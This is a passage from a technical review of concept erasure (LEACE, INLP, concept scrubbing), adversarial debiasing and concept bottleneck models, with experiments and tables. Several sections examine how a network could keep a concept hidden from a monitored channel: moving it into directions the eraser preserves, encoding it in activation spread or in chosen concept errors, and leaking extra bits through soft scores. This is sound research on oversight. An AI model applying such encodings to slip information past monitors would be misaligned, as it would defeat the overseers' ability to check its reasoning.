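Both new features are multiples of x2, which has zero covariance with Z, so they also have zero covariance with Z. The mean squared change is the average of (x1 − x2/2)², which is 2 − 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. Deleting x1 gives (0, x2), which also has zero covariance with Z, but the mean squared change is then the average of x1², which is 2. INLP's two rounds produce a mean squared change of 4.

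LEACE does better than deletion because x2 correlates with x1 but not with Z, so LEACE can rebuild part of x1 from x2 without bringing the concept back. It is an oblique projection, meaning it moves points at a slant rather than at right angles to the space that remains.

On the biographies, *LEACE* reduced a logistic regression's accuracy at recovering gender to chance. It needs no iterative training and was about a hundred times faster than RLACE. Accuracy at predicting profession fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the gap between men and women fell from 0.198 to 0.084.

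### Scrubbing every layer of a language model

In a language model, the side pathway runs through many layers, and erasing a concept at one of them may not be enough because later layers can recompute it. INLP deletes too much to be usable at every layer, since the model's output would collapse into gibberish. Concept scrubbing, also from *LEACE*, makes smaller edits, one layer at a time:

1. Run labelled text through the model as far as the input to the first layer, and fit a LEACE eraser to the activations there.
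2. Erase the concept and pass the edited activations through the layer.
3. Fit a new eraser to the activations that come out, and continue in the same way to the last layer.

The order matters because each edit changes the input to every later layer. If an engineer fitted all the erasers to the unedited model and then applied them together, the later ones might fail to remove some of the concept.

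*LEACE* tested this on seven language models by erasing part-of-speech information from the input to each layer. The models came from Meta's LLaMA and EleutherAI's Pythia families and ranged from 160 million to 30 billion parameters. An automatic tagger supplied the labels. The erasers were fitted on about four million tokens and evaluated on another four million.

Almost any edit harms a network a little, so the experiment included a control that erased as many random directions as there were part-of-speech directions. It also included SAL, an older method that uses an orthogonal projection to delete the directions that covary with part of speech, as deleting x1 does in the small example. The table gives each model's loss in bits per byte, where lower is better. The last column gives the loss from predicting each token from its overall frequency alone.

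| Model | No erasure | Random erasure | LEACE | SAL | Frequency only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

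Random erasure made little difference, while LEACE more than doubled the loss of every model. *LEACE* takes this as strong evidence that language models rely heavily on part-of-speech information in linear form. SAL achieves the same linear guardedness but increases the loss more, so at least some of its effect must come from damage to other information. Using SAL alone would therefore have overestimated how much the models depend on parts of speech.

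The LEACE figures probably include some damage of this kind too. Three of the scrubbed Pythia models did worse than predicting from token frequencies alone, and losing part-of-speech information shouldn't make a model worse than a method that ignores context. More likely, the frozen later layers received activations unlike any that occurred in training. The random control doesn't rule this out, since a few random directions usually carry much less of the variation in the activations than directions that separate nouns from verbs.

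In some models, scrubbing also made the activations grow until the computation failed, because LEACE's oblique projection can lengthen a vector, which a perpendicular projection cannot do. The fix was to blend the LEACE matrix with the perpendicular one whenever the total variance would otherwise increase. Both matrices satisfy PΣ_XZ = 0, so any blend of them does too, and the guarantee still holds.

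### The limits of the guarantee

The guarantee covers only linear readers. The INLP paper warned that nonlinear classifiers could recover the attribute, and *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues, 2022) found that protection against one type of nonlinear classifier doesn't transfer to others. *LEACE* conjectures that, without detailed knowledge of how the data arose, no practical edit could defeat every nonlinear reader while preserving the rest of the representation. Linear erasure is still useful as part of a nonlinear method. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025), for example, applies a LEACE-style projection first because its nonlinear step doesn't guarantee equal means.

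This limit matters less when the reader is linear, like CB-LLM's final layer. A projection just before that layer would do directly what CB-LLM's linear adversary could only approximate through training.

The guarantee is also exact only on the data used to fit the eraser. LEACE estimates means and covariances from a sample. New text from the same source will have slightly different averages, and text from another source may have very different ones. INLP similarly assumes a large training sample from the same distribution as the test data, which Ravfogel and colleagues say is hard to achieve in practice.

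Fitting an eraser makes the class means equal on the examples used to fit it, so a linear attacker trained on those examples will learn nothing. A fair test has to train the attacker on other examples.

Even on the fitting data, the guarantee holds for the whole dataset but not necessarily for each part of it. The average representations of men and women may match across all the biographies and still differ among the nurses. To reduce this problem, Ravfogel and colleagues trained each INLP classifier on people from one randomly chosen profession. The same gap could affect a monitored channel, because the network's final step uses several concepts together. Even if one concept has been removed from a side pathway on average, the pathway may still reveal it once another concept is known.

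Finally, someone has to label the concept, although LEACE needs labels only to fit the eraser, which can then edit unlabelled inputs. Erasing each yes-or-no concept can remove one direction. A language model with several billion parameters typically has a few thousand dimensions at each layer, so erasing all 33,000 of Steerling-8B's concepts could remove every direction in the side pathway, unless many of the concepts shared directions.

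### Frozen models and models that can adapt

So far, the main use of projection has been to edit finished networks. An eraser that changes a representation as little as possible makes sense there, because the later layers expect activations like those they met in training. The smallest change overall may still damage what matters most for the task, however. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, add a second requirement. Their method, SPLINCE (also written SPLICE), finds the smallest change that satisfies both

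PΣ_XZ = 0 and PΣ_XY = Σ_XY

where Y is the task label. The second condition keeps the representation's covariance with the task exactly as it was. Suppose that in the small example this covariance is (1, 1). LEACE would change it to (1/2, 1). SPLINCE maps (x1, x2) to (x2, x2), which preserves it, at the price of a mean squared change of 2 instead of 1.5. No projection can meet both conditions if the concept and the task covary with the same direction.

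Holstege and colleagues applied this to the last layer of Llama models that were completing sentences about people with various jobs. They wanted to remove stereotypes, such as plumbers being men, and keep facts, such as waitresses being women. In the original Llama 2 7B, a one-point rise in a job's stereotype score multiplied the odds of "he" over "she" by 3.59. LEACE reduced this factor to 0.85 and SPLINCE to 0.79, where 1 would mean no effect. The factor for factual gender was 15.71 in the original model, 12.14 after LEACE and 24.27 after SPLINCE. SPLINCE therefore kept the factual signal but strengthened it well beyond its original level. It also sometimes fails on middle layers.

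All these refinements depend on the reader staying frozen. Holstege and colleagues prove that if an engineer refits a linear layer after the projection, with no penalty on the size of its weights, every projection that deletes the same directions leads to the same predictions. In the small example, the three results (0, x2), (x2/2, x2) and (x2, x2) contain only x2, and a refitted layer can rescale x2 by any factor, so all three lead to the same predictions.

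Refitting can also undo some of the practical benefit. When *LEACE* refitted the profession classifier on the erased biographies, accuracy rose from 77.3% to 78.1%, but the gap between men and women rose from 0.084 to 0.158. Gender was still linearly guarded across the dataset, but the refitted classifier may have found differences between men and women within particular professions, which the guarantee doesn't cover.

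Deeper networks can adapt further. The research group EleutherAI tried a variant of LEACE that looks up each example's true label before editing it. *Oracle LEACE* reports that networks trained from scratch on the edited data often became better at extracting the concept than networks trained on the original data.

For example, suppose a representation is a single number, which is 0 or 1 equally often in the first class and 0 or 2 equally often in the second. A value of 0 could then belong to either class. The class means are 0.5 and 1, so the label-dependent eraser adds 0.25 to every value in the first class and subtracts 0.25 from every value in the second. The first class now has the values 0.25 and 1.25, and the second has −0.25 and 1.75. The means are equal, but each value now belongs to only one class. Ordinary LEACE can't add information about the label in this way, because it applies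 the same formula to every input.

*Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (2025) tested more systematically how erasing features from training data affects learning, using image classification. Networks tend to learn simple statistics such as averages first, and LEACE, which removes differences between class averages, consistently slowed their learning. A stronger eraser that also removed quadratic information had mixed effects. It sometimes backfired, and after many passes through the data the network reached a lower loss than it had on the original images. As a constraint on training, projection is only partly successful if it just slows learning, because a network that trains long enough may still find the information that remains.

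In these experiments, the erased data stayed fixed and only the layers after the eraser could adapt. In a network trained with a projection on its side pathway, the layers before the eraser adapt too. If the eraser never changes, those layers can move the concept to a part of the representation that the eraser preserves. For example, the map from (x1, x2) to (x2/2, x2) discards x1 and keeps x2 unchanged, so if the network learned to encode the concept in x2, the concept would pass through the eraser intact.

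An engineer could refit the eraser throughout training to keep the class means equal. But the network could still encode the concept in the spread of its activations, writing 0 for one class and either −1 or +1 for the other. *LEACE* proposes building concept scrubbing into training, but leaves open whether the optimiser would get around it with such nonlinear encodings.

The risk depends partly on which layers follow the eraser. Nonlinear layers can learn to decode the spread. If only a linear final layer follows, the spread can't make a token's average score differ between classes, although scores for individual inputs can still vary more in one class than in another.

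## The case for distrust: protected attributes recovered after debiasing

Researchers who distrust removal accept that it has some effect, but they argue that a network trained against a test mostly learns to defeat that test, so passing it is little evidence that the network would pass another. *Provably Fair Representations* (2017) was early to object that previous methods relied only on the failure of one particular learner. The best evidence for distrust comes from experiments in which researchers trained new attackers on the debiased representations.

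### The tweet experiments

Elazar and Goldberg ran the best-known of these checks in 2018. They trained networks on two tasks with no inherent link to demographics: deciding whether a tweet was positive or negative, and deciding whether it had mentioned another user. The sentiment labels came from the tweets' emojis, which were deleted from the text. The attributes to hide were the author's race, gender and age. The race labels came from a corpus that infers race from location and word choice, so in practice they mark dialect, either African-American or Standard American English. The gender and age labels came from 436 Twitter users whose profiles annotators had checked by hand.

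The encoder was an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a tweet word by word and outputs 300 numbers. One small network predicted the task label from these numbers, while an adversary of the same design tried to predict the attribute through a gradient reversal layer. Elazar and Goldberg then trained an attacker with the adversary's architecture on the same tweets. They balanced the data so that each group wrote half the tweets under each task label. Guessing the attribute would therefore be right 50% of the time, and keeping it in the encoding had no obvious benefit for the task.

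Without an adversary, the attacker recovered race from the sentiment model 64.5% of the time. When an adversary was added to training, its accuracy soon dropped to around chance and stayed there. After 50 passes through the data it was 49.0%, equivalent to 51.0% with its answers swapped. The attacker still recovered race 56.0% of the time. Luck is not a plausible explanation, because guessing on the roughly 10,000 test tweets would score within one point of 50% about 95% of the time.

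The other pairs of task and attribute showed the same pattern, with every adversary near 50%:

| Task | Hidden attribute | Attacker, no adversary | Attacker, after adversarial training | Task accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4%, 64.7% |
| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2%, 81.5% |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5%, 75.6% |
| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7%, 72.5% |

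As Elazar and Goldberg note, adversarial training reduced leakage in every row, but the size of the reduction varied a lot. It removed more than half of the attacker's advantage over guessing in the first row but only about a sixth for gender, a difference that the adversary's score did not show.

Elazar and Goldberg also attacked the representations of 166,000 tweets they had not used in the adversarial training, and accuracy at recovering race from the sentiment model rose to 59.7%. This test is closer to how people would use such a system, since they would mostly run it on new text.

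They then checked whether overfitting could explain the gap. The encoder and adversary might have learned to remove the attributes completely from the training tweets but not from other tweets. If so, an attacker working only with training tweets should fail to recover the attributes. They trained attackers on 90% of the training set and tested them on the other 10%. Accuracy ranged from 58.1% to 64.3%, so the attributes had survived in the training data too.

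An attacker with 56% accuracy has a value of 0.56 + 0.56 − 1 = 0.12 on the scale that Madras and colleagues used for their fairness bound. A lender who approved everyone the attacker placed in one group would produce a 12-point gap in approval rates. If the attacker's errors were evenly spread, the lender would approve 56% of one group and 44% of the other, a ratio of 0.79, which is just below the four-fifths threshold that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission advocates. This is a bad case, since few real classifiers would act on the recovered attribute alone, but a better attacker might exist and would allow a larger gap.

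### Attempts to strengthen the adversary

Elazar and Goldberg tried to close the gap in three main ways, and each helped in at least one case. Widening the adversary's hidden layer from 300 units to 8,000 lowered gender recovery from 58.5% to 55.4%. For age, 500 units worked best, with recovery at 54.3%. For race in the sentiment model, no wider adversary did better than the original.

Giving the adversary more weight reduced recovery of age to 53.2%, but accuracy on the mention task fell to 69.0%. The same weight stopped the network from learning the sentiment task at all.

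Using several adversaries with different starting weights reduced the recovery of race from the sentiment model the most. Five adversaries lowered it to 54.8%, though two gave 57.4%, slightly worse than a single adversary. Adding adversaries also made training less stable. With five, task accuracy stayed at chance for the first five passes through the data, and with ten the network never learned the task. Combining the approaches didn't improve the results.

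When the researchers skewed the sentiment data so that race correlated with the task label, a single adversary reduced recovery from 73.5% to 60.6%. Wider adversaries reduced it less, to between 63.8% and 69.4%, and five adversaries reduced it to 58.6%.

Other researchers had similar trouble with stability. *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (2018), which otherwise supports the method, calls it "hard to get right and often touchy" and warns that the wrong settings quickly make training diverge.

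An engineer who tries twenty settings and keeps the one with the lowest attacker score is also selecting against that attacker. An unbiased estimate would then need another attacker that played no part in the choice.

### Why a new attacker does better

Elazar and Goldberg called it surprising that an attacker identical to the adversary found information the adversary had missed. They did not settle on a cause, and their analyses of where the leak was do not explain it. Tweets that attackers consistently classified correctly tended to contain rarer words, which may have received too few training updates for the adversary to remove the protected information. The researchers also combined parts of a leaky encoder and a well-guarded one. An attacker recovered race 67.8% of the time from the leaky recurrent layer with the guarded word vectors, against 59.3% for the opposite combination, so most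 of the leak came from the recurrent layer.

The usual explanation is that the adversary never finishes learning because the encoder changes at every step, while the attacker can train for as long as necessary on a fixed encoder. A toy model shows how large this effect could be. Suppose the encoder represents a concept Z, which is +1 or −1, as the single number R = aZ, and the adversary predicts Z from the sign of wR. The adversary adjusts w to make the product aw larger, and the encoder adjusts a to make it smaller. This is the game from the section on adversarial training in which two players circle the solution without reaching it. The adversary is always right during the half of each cycle when a and w have the same sign and always wrong during the other half, so its accuracy averages 50%. Yet a new classifier trained on the frozen encoder recovers Z every time, unless a is exactly zero.

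Moyer and colleagues, who met the same gap in tabular data in 2018, give a more general account. The independence proof assumes the best possible adversary, whose average loss equals H(C|R). Any weaker adversary has a higher loss, so in general

I(C;R) ≥ H(C) − L_adv

Adversarial training pushes the right-hand side towards zero, but this sets no upper limit on the left-hand side, which is the quantity that matters. A weak adversary also gives the encoder poor gradients, which are little help in identifying what still has to be hidden.

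Moyer and colleagues instead minimise an upper bound on I(C;R). Their method penalises the representation for carrying any information about the input, while rewarding a decoder that can rebuild the input from the representation and the attribute together. Because the decoder is already given the attribute, encoding it in the representation doesn't help reconstruction. On census data, new attackers recovered gender 88.8% of the time from a re-implementation of Xie and colleagues' adversarial method, and 77.6% of the time from Moyer and colleagues' method. Always guessing the majority would score 67.5%. Task accuracy was similar, at 83.1% and 84.2% respectively. Moyer and colleagues repeated the audit with four attackers, from logistic regression to a network with three hidden layers, and their method leaked the least each time. They could not reproduce the low leakage that Xie and colleagues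 had reported, and say they may have accidentally built a stronger attacker.

Timing is probably only part of the explanation. Elazar and Goldberg tried training the adversary before letting it influence the encoder, but this didn't help. Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021), in *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training*, gave each adversary up to 100 passes through the data. *Balancing out Bias* (2021), which follows their method, gives the adversary 60 passes for every one by the main network. That should greatly reduce the lag. Yet in Han and colleagues' experiments, a simple linear attacker still recovered race 84.3% of the time, compared with 85.6% without an adversary. The adversary may have detected race but had too little weight in training to get it removed, since Han and colleagues chose that weight partly to keep task accuracy high. They attribute the result partly to the pretrained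 encoder, which stayed frozen during training.

Paul, Ferrari and colleagues (2026) found the same gap in biology. In *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability*, they predicted the age of mice from gene activity while using an adversary to hide attributes of the samples, such as which dataset they came from. The adversary's loss rose and levelled off, as it should when removal works. A logistic regression trained afterwards still recovered a considerable signal, though in most cases the signal shrank as the adversary's weight increased. Paul and colleagues point to the adversary's limited capacity and to the correlation between some attributes and the target, which means the network loses accuracy by discarding those attributes. That correlation may well be a cause in the mouse data, but it can't easily explain the result on the balanced tweets.

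### Does the recovered signal generalise?

The main reply to the tweet experiments came a year later, in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited*. Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues (2019), including Elazar, examined whether the attackers had learned anything about gender and age, or only about the particular tweets sampled. The gender and age data contained up to 1,000 tweets from each of 436 people and had originally been split at random, so an attacker could do well by recognising individual authors' habits.

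Barrett and colleagues set aside test tweets by authors who did not appear in the training data. After adversarial training, the attackers scored 53.5% for age and 53.7% for gender, which is low but still significantly above chance. They then tried the same attackers on other sources. On tweets by 100 new authors, the gender attacker scored 52.6%, not significantly different from guessing. No attacker beat chance on hotel reviews or social media posts. The one clear exception was the age attacker on blogs, which scored 55.1%.

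The model trained without an adversary behaved similarly. Its age attacker scored 67.9% on the new authors from the original source and between 50% and 51% everywhere else. Barrett and colleagues conclude that the leaks were correlations specific to one sample and would not bias decisions about new people.

This considerably weakens the gender and age results. It has less bearing on race, which Barrett and colleagues did not test. The race corpus drew on 2.8 million users, so few authors would recur, and recovery of race increased on unseen tweets. Barrett and colleagues describe their findings as "orthogonal" to the 2018 paper's main claim, that adversarial training doesn't always remove bias. The adversary had also trained on the same sample in which the attacker found these correlations, and it still missed them. A code that works only on data like the training data could be enough to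 bypass a monitored channel, as long as people use the network on similar data.

### A definition that missed most of the bias

An attacker trains a different classifier but still tests whether the attribute can be predicted. In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) examined debiasing work on word embeddings (sets of word vectors such as GloVe) in which the definition of bias was itself too narrow. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2016) had defined a word's gender bias as its projection on the difference between the vectors for "he" and "she". They set this projection to zero for every word that isn't inherently gendered. Zhao and colleagues (2018) trained new embeddings that concentrated gender in one coordinate, which users could then drop. Under the projection definition, which both groups used, both methods greatly reduced bias.

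Gonen and Goldberg took the 1,000 words with the strongest bias in the original embeddings, half male and half female, and used an algorithm to sort their debiased vectors into two clusters without gender labels. The clusters matched the original bias for 92.5% of words under the first method, down from 99.9% before debiasing, and for 85.6% under the second, down from 100%. They also trained a nonlinear classifier on 1,000 biased words and tested it on 4,000 others. It identified the original bias for 88.9% of the test words under the first method and 96.5% under the second.

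The bias survived because words stay close to their old neighbours. "Nurse" was no longer nearer to explicitly female words, but it was still near "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". The arithmetic is simple. If g is the gender direction, scaled to length 1, the similarity of two words v and w is

v·w = (v·g)(w·g) + (similarity in all other directions)

Suppose "nurse" and "receptionist" each have a gender component of 0.2 and an overall similarity of 0.60. Deleting the gender direction g removes only 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so the similarity is still 0.56. Gonen and Goldberg argue that the gender direction is a way to measure a word's association with gender but doesn't determine it.

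Supporters of projection can fairly reply that this direction was picked by hand, whereas INLP and LEACE learn theirs from labels. However, LEACE's guarantee would not cover a nonlinear classifier like Gonen and Goldberg's either. It is also unclear how much of the remaining structure should be removed. Nurses and caregivers do similar work, and removing that similarity to hide gender would make the embedding worse.

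### Removal that makes a clean model worse

*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) goes further and argues that removal can do harm. It examines the classifier that both INLP and adversarial training use to find the concept. It proves that this classifier will often use task features as well as concept features, even in the easiest case, where the two sets of features are separate and the concept features alone predict the concept perfectly with a linear boundary.

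The proof concerns max-margin classifiers, which choose the boundary that leaves the widest gap to the nearest examples. (Under mild conditions, ordinary logistic training on separable data ends up in the same place.) A small example shows what happens. Give each person a profession reading and a gender reading, and suppose there are four equally common kinds of people:

| Person | Profession reading | Gender reading | Profession reading after one INLP step | Gender reading after one INLP step |
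|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Woman B | −1 | 3 | −2 | 2 |
| Man A | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Man B | 1 | −3 | 2 | −2 |

A classifier that uses only the gender reading is always right, and its nearest examples are 1 unit from the boundary. A classifier that adds the gender and profession readings is also always right, because the sum is 2 for every woman and −2 for every man. Its nearest examples are 1.41 units from the boundary, so max-margin training selects it over the first. The selected classifier gives profession as much weight as gender, although profession adds nothing to its accuracy.

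INLP then deletes this slanted direction, which mixes the two features. Woman A and Man B had the same profession reading, so a fair classifier that used only profession treated them alike. After the projection their readings are 0 and 2, so the same classifier now treats them differently because of their gender. Gender is still partly predictable, so INLP would run a second step, which would delete everything because there are only two dimensions.

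LEACE avoids the problem in this example. The average woman has readings of (0, 2) and the average man (0, −2), so LEACE changes only the gender reading. If profession and gender correlated on average, LEACE would have to change the profession reading too. Kumar and colleagues conjecture that any method based on a probing classifier will fail in similar ways. LEACE, which appeared the following year, needs no such classifier.

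Kumar and colleagues prove that, in adversarial training, an encoder that still uses the concept can give the adversary the same accuracy as one that has dropped it, while leaving a wider margin on the main task. Under further assumptions about the hardest examples, the encoder that uses the concept also scores better on the combined training objective. The proof doesn't depend on the adversary lagging behind the encoder, so training the adversary longer wouldn't fix the problem.

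The proofs assume a frozen representation and linear layers. To test whether the problem appears without these assumptions, Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model, on real text. They first built clean classifiers by training only on examples that shared the same value of the concept, so that the classifier could not learn to rely on it. A sound method for removing the concept should leave such a classifier unchanged.

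One task was to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, and the concept was the presence of words like "nobody". INLP eventually reduced the clean classifier to random guessing unless concept and label were uncorrelated, in which case it left the classifier intact. On two tweet datasets, accuracy fell below 60%. Engineers usually stop INLP before it does this much damage, but the classifier can still end up relying on the concept. In a synthetic test where concept and label agreed 80% of the time, Kumar and colleagues stopped when task accuracy began to drop. Changing the irrelevant concept then moved the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points.

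The spuriousness score measures how much worse a classifier does than a clean one on examples where the usual correlation breaks. If a classifier scores 60% on these examples and a clean one scores 80%, its spuriousness score is 1 − 60/80 = 0.25. Adversarial training lowered this score on the contradiction task but left it well above zero, and it made no significant difference on the tweets. In a separate test, adversarial training made a clean classifier start to rely on the concept.

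Kumar and colleagues also criticise the attacker test. A representation can contain a feature that the classifier ignores, so they don't accept recovery of the protected attribute as proof that removal failed. And if the concept and the task label agree 80% of the time, a probe can score 80% on the concept by predicting the task label. Elazar and Goldberg avoided this second problem by training and testing their attackers on balanced data.

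### Fairer decisions from leaky representations

The best results from later adversarial methods concern the model's decisions more than its representations. Han and colleagues built on the earlier idea of using several adversaries by adding a penalty when two of them rely on overlapping features, because adversaries that differ only in their starting weights tend to learn the same thing. They trained on tweets in which race correlated with sentiment and tested on balanced ones. Their fairness measure is the gap between the two racial groups in how often the model correctly recognises a positive case. They also tested whether a linear attacker could recover race from the last hidden layer and from the model's output scores. The figures are averages over ten runs.

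| Method | Task accuracy | Fairness gap | Race recovered from hidden layer | Race recovered from output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 71.6% | 31.8 | 85.6% | 70.1% |
| INLP | 68.5% | 25.1 | 66.6% | 66.2% |
| One adversary | 74.3% | 13.0 | 84.3% | 61.5% |
| Three ordinary adversaries | 74.1% | 12.0 | 85.3% | 63.2% |
| Three diverse adversaries | 74.5% | 8.4 | 84.5% | 61.1% |

Adversarial training failed almost completely to remove race from the hidden layer, and INLP did much better, but adversarial training produced fairer decisions. Training with three diverse adversaries cut the fairness gap by about three quarters. It also improved accuracy, because relying on race lowers accuracy when the test data no longer contain the correlation. Shen, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Does Representational Fairness Imply Empirical Fairness?*, compared a wider set of methods on tweets and biographies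 and found no correlation between how much a representation leaks and how fair the predictions are.

This is a strong reply if the aim is fair decisions, because it suggests that protected information left in the representation may do little harm. The reply is weaker if the aim is to guard against a side pathway, because race remained almost fully available in the hidden layer and only the final layer had learned to use it less. If an engineer retrained that layer for another purpose, it could start using race again.

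Other methods don't train against an adversary. *A Novel Estimator of Mutual Information for Learning to Disentangle Textual Representations* (2021) penalises an estimate of the mutual information directly and reports better trade-offs than adversarial training on two fairness tasks. *FairNVT* (2026) adds random noise to the part of an image model's representation that carries the sensitive attribute. In its audit, which is tougher than most, attackers with ten hidden layers gained only about one percentage point over attackers with three. But attackers recovered the attribute more easily when they averaged several noisy copies of the same representation, and the paper states that some sensitive information remains. Newer methods don't always help, either. On one image benchmark, *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (2026) reports lower accuracy for the worst-served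 group after debiasing than before.

*Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) proves a limit that applies even to a perfect method. The paper calls removal effective if it takes out sensitive information that ordinary training would have kept, and harmless if the representation loses nothing that helps predict the answer. In the paper's idealised setting, ordinary training keeps sensitive information only when it helps with the task. Removal can therefore be effective only if the information was useful in the training data, and harmless only if it is useless in the test data. So removal can't be both effective and harmless when the training and test data come from the same distribution.

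The proof covers a predictor that uses only the cleaned representation, so it doesn't apply when the final step can also read the concept from an accurate monitored channel. In that case, erasing the concept from the side pathway doesn't have to reduce accuracy, so measuring accuracy wouldn't show whether the erasure had failed.

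## The case for closing the side pathway by design

If a network has no side pathway, nobody has to check whether training removed the information from it. The output is f(c) instead of f(c, r), and the monitor's condition, I(Y;R|C) = 0, holds for every input because there is no R. A stronger attacker can't overturn this because it follows from the network's architecture, whatever the network learned. Supporters accept some loss of accuracy in return for a guarantee that training against an adversary can't give.

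Closing the side pathway guarantees only that all the information behind the output passes through the channel. The channel's labels may not describe all of it. Training still rewards the network as much as before for using information the labels leave out, and that information can now travel only through the channel.

### Extra information in the concept scores

The clearest demonstration comes from *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), which tested strict bottlenecks on datasets whose concept labels carry no information about the answer. A bottleneck that passes on only the concepts should therefore be right about half the time. Networks that passed on soft concepts, meaning scores anywhere between 0 and 1, were highly accurate. When the same kind of network passed on hard concepts, rounded to 0 or 1, accuracy fell to about 50%, so the extra accuracy must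 have come from the decimals.

*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) also attributes the failures it reports to the flexibility of soft scores. It adds that making the scores uncorrelated doesn't fully prevent leakage, because uncorrelated scores can still depend on each other and one score can still encode several concepts. The paper does find leaked information useful for suggesting concepts missing from the list.

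*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of leakage. In concepts-task leakage, a learned concept has more mutual information with the answer than the true concept has. In interconcept leakage, the learned concepts predict one another better than the true concepts do. A "wing colour" score might also reveal the shape of the beak. Interconcept leakage is a particular problem for interventions, because overwriting the beak score leaves a copy of the old value in the wing score.

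Even an accurate concept score may rest on the wrong evidence. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and Bhatt (2021) used attribution methods, which estimate which parts of an image affect a score. They found that the learned concepts didn't correspond to anything meaningful in the images. This finding is only as reliable as the attribution methods, but it concerns the layers between the image and the concept scores, which are still opaque and which a strict bottleneck doesn't constrain.

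### Hard concepts and separate training

Rounding is the obvious remedy, but researchers disagree about whether it stops leakage completely. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* holds that a hard bottleneck can't leak by definition, while *Promises and Pitfalls* argues that leakage may persist whatever form the concepts take. Makonnen and colleagues interpret the earlier evidence as showing that hard concepts still leak, but less than soft ones.

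Much of the disagreement comes down to how the network is trained. There are three standard ways to train a bottleneck:

- In joint training, the concept predictor and the label predictor learn together, so the task loss shapes the concepts.
- In sequential training, the concept predictor learns first, and the label predictor then learns from its outputs.
- In independent training, the label predictor learns from the true concepts and meets predicted ones only when the network is in use.

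The claim that hard concepts can't leak assumes that concept learning is independent of the task. Under joint training, rounding alone doesn't prevent leakage, because the network can encode information in which concepts it gets wrong. Suppose it gets four of 112 yes-or-no concepts wrong on each bird photograph. There are about 6.2 million ways to choose those four, and the network needs only 200 of them to encode the species.

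Without joint training, the concept predictor isn't optimized for the task, so the task loss can't lead it to produce such a code, but one may arise by accident. Suppose the predictor tends to mistake dark brown wings for black ones, and only one of two otherwise similar species has dark brown wings. The mistake then identifies the species. A label predictor trained sequentially would learn to use this mistake. One trained independently would not, because it was trained only on the true concepts, which are the same for both species. Independent training therefore prevents the label predictor from learning to use the extra information, though it doesn't remove all of it.

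The drawback is that the label predictor can't learn to compensate for concept errors either. Koh and colleagues found that all three kinds of training gave task error comparable to that of ordinary networks, but the loss of accuracy can be large when the answer depends on many concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of checking a completed Sudoku board, which is valid only if all 27 rows, columns and blocks are. If a network judges each one correctly 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will reject 1 − 0.99²⁷, or about 24%, of valid boards. Soft scores could show which judgements are doubtful, but rounding them discards that information.

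*Towards learning to explain* tries to recover some of the uncertainty with Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network several times with random neurons switched off and averages the results. Averaging soft predictions still leaked information, but averaging hard predictions removed the spurious accuracy while keeping some measure of uncertainty.

### A penalty on surplus information

Ordinary concept training teaches a network to produce a score z that predicts its concept c. The Minimal Concept Bottleneck Model of Almudévar and colleagues keeps the scores soft but also trains the network to make z predictable from c. It does this by penalising an upper bound on I(Z;X|C), the information about the input x that the score carries beyond its concept.

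For a yes-or-no concept, the penalty works as follows. The target score is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent, and the network adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every score. If the average score for some input is μ when the target is 3, the penalty is

(μ − 3)² / 2

Suppose the network encodes a hidden bit by setting its target to 2.5 on some inputs and 3.5 on others. The penalty is 0.125 nats, or 0.18 bits, so the score can leak at most 0.18 bits on average. To hide a whole bit, the network would have to move its target by about 1.2 in each direction and incur a much larger penalty. Moyer and colleagues pointed out that adversarial training, by contrast, gives only a lower bound on the remaining information.

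The bound applies to each score separately, so small leaks can add up across scores. With 64 concepts, shifts of this size could carry up to 11.5 bits in total, more than the 3.3 bits needed to identify one of ten classes.

To measure leakage, Almudévar and colleagues left some relevant attributes off the concept list and trained classifiers to estimate how much of the uncertainty about those attributes the scores removed for someone who already knew the listed concepts. The table shows these percentages and the accuracy on the main task. MPI3D and Shapes3D contain images of simple objects, and the other datasets contain photographs of everyday categories, birds and animals.

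| Dataset | Leakage, no penalty | Leakage, light penalty | Leakage, heavy penalty | Accuracy, no penalty | Accuracy, light penalty | Accuracy, heavy penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 28.1% | 10.7% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 92.7% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D | 18.1% | 2.5% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5% | 18.0% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 72.4% | 70.5% |
| CUB (birds) | 3.8% | 3.4% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 78.3% | 73.5% |
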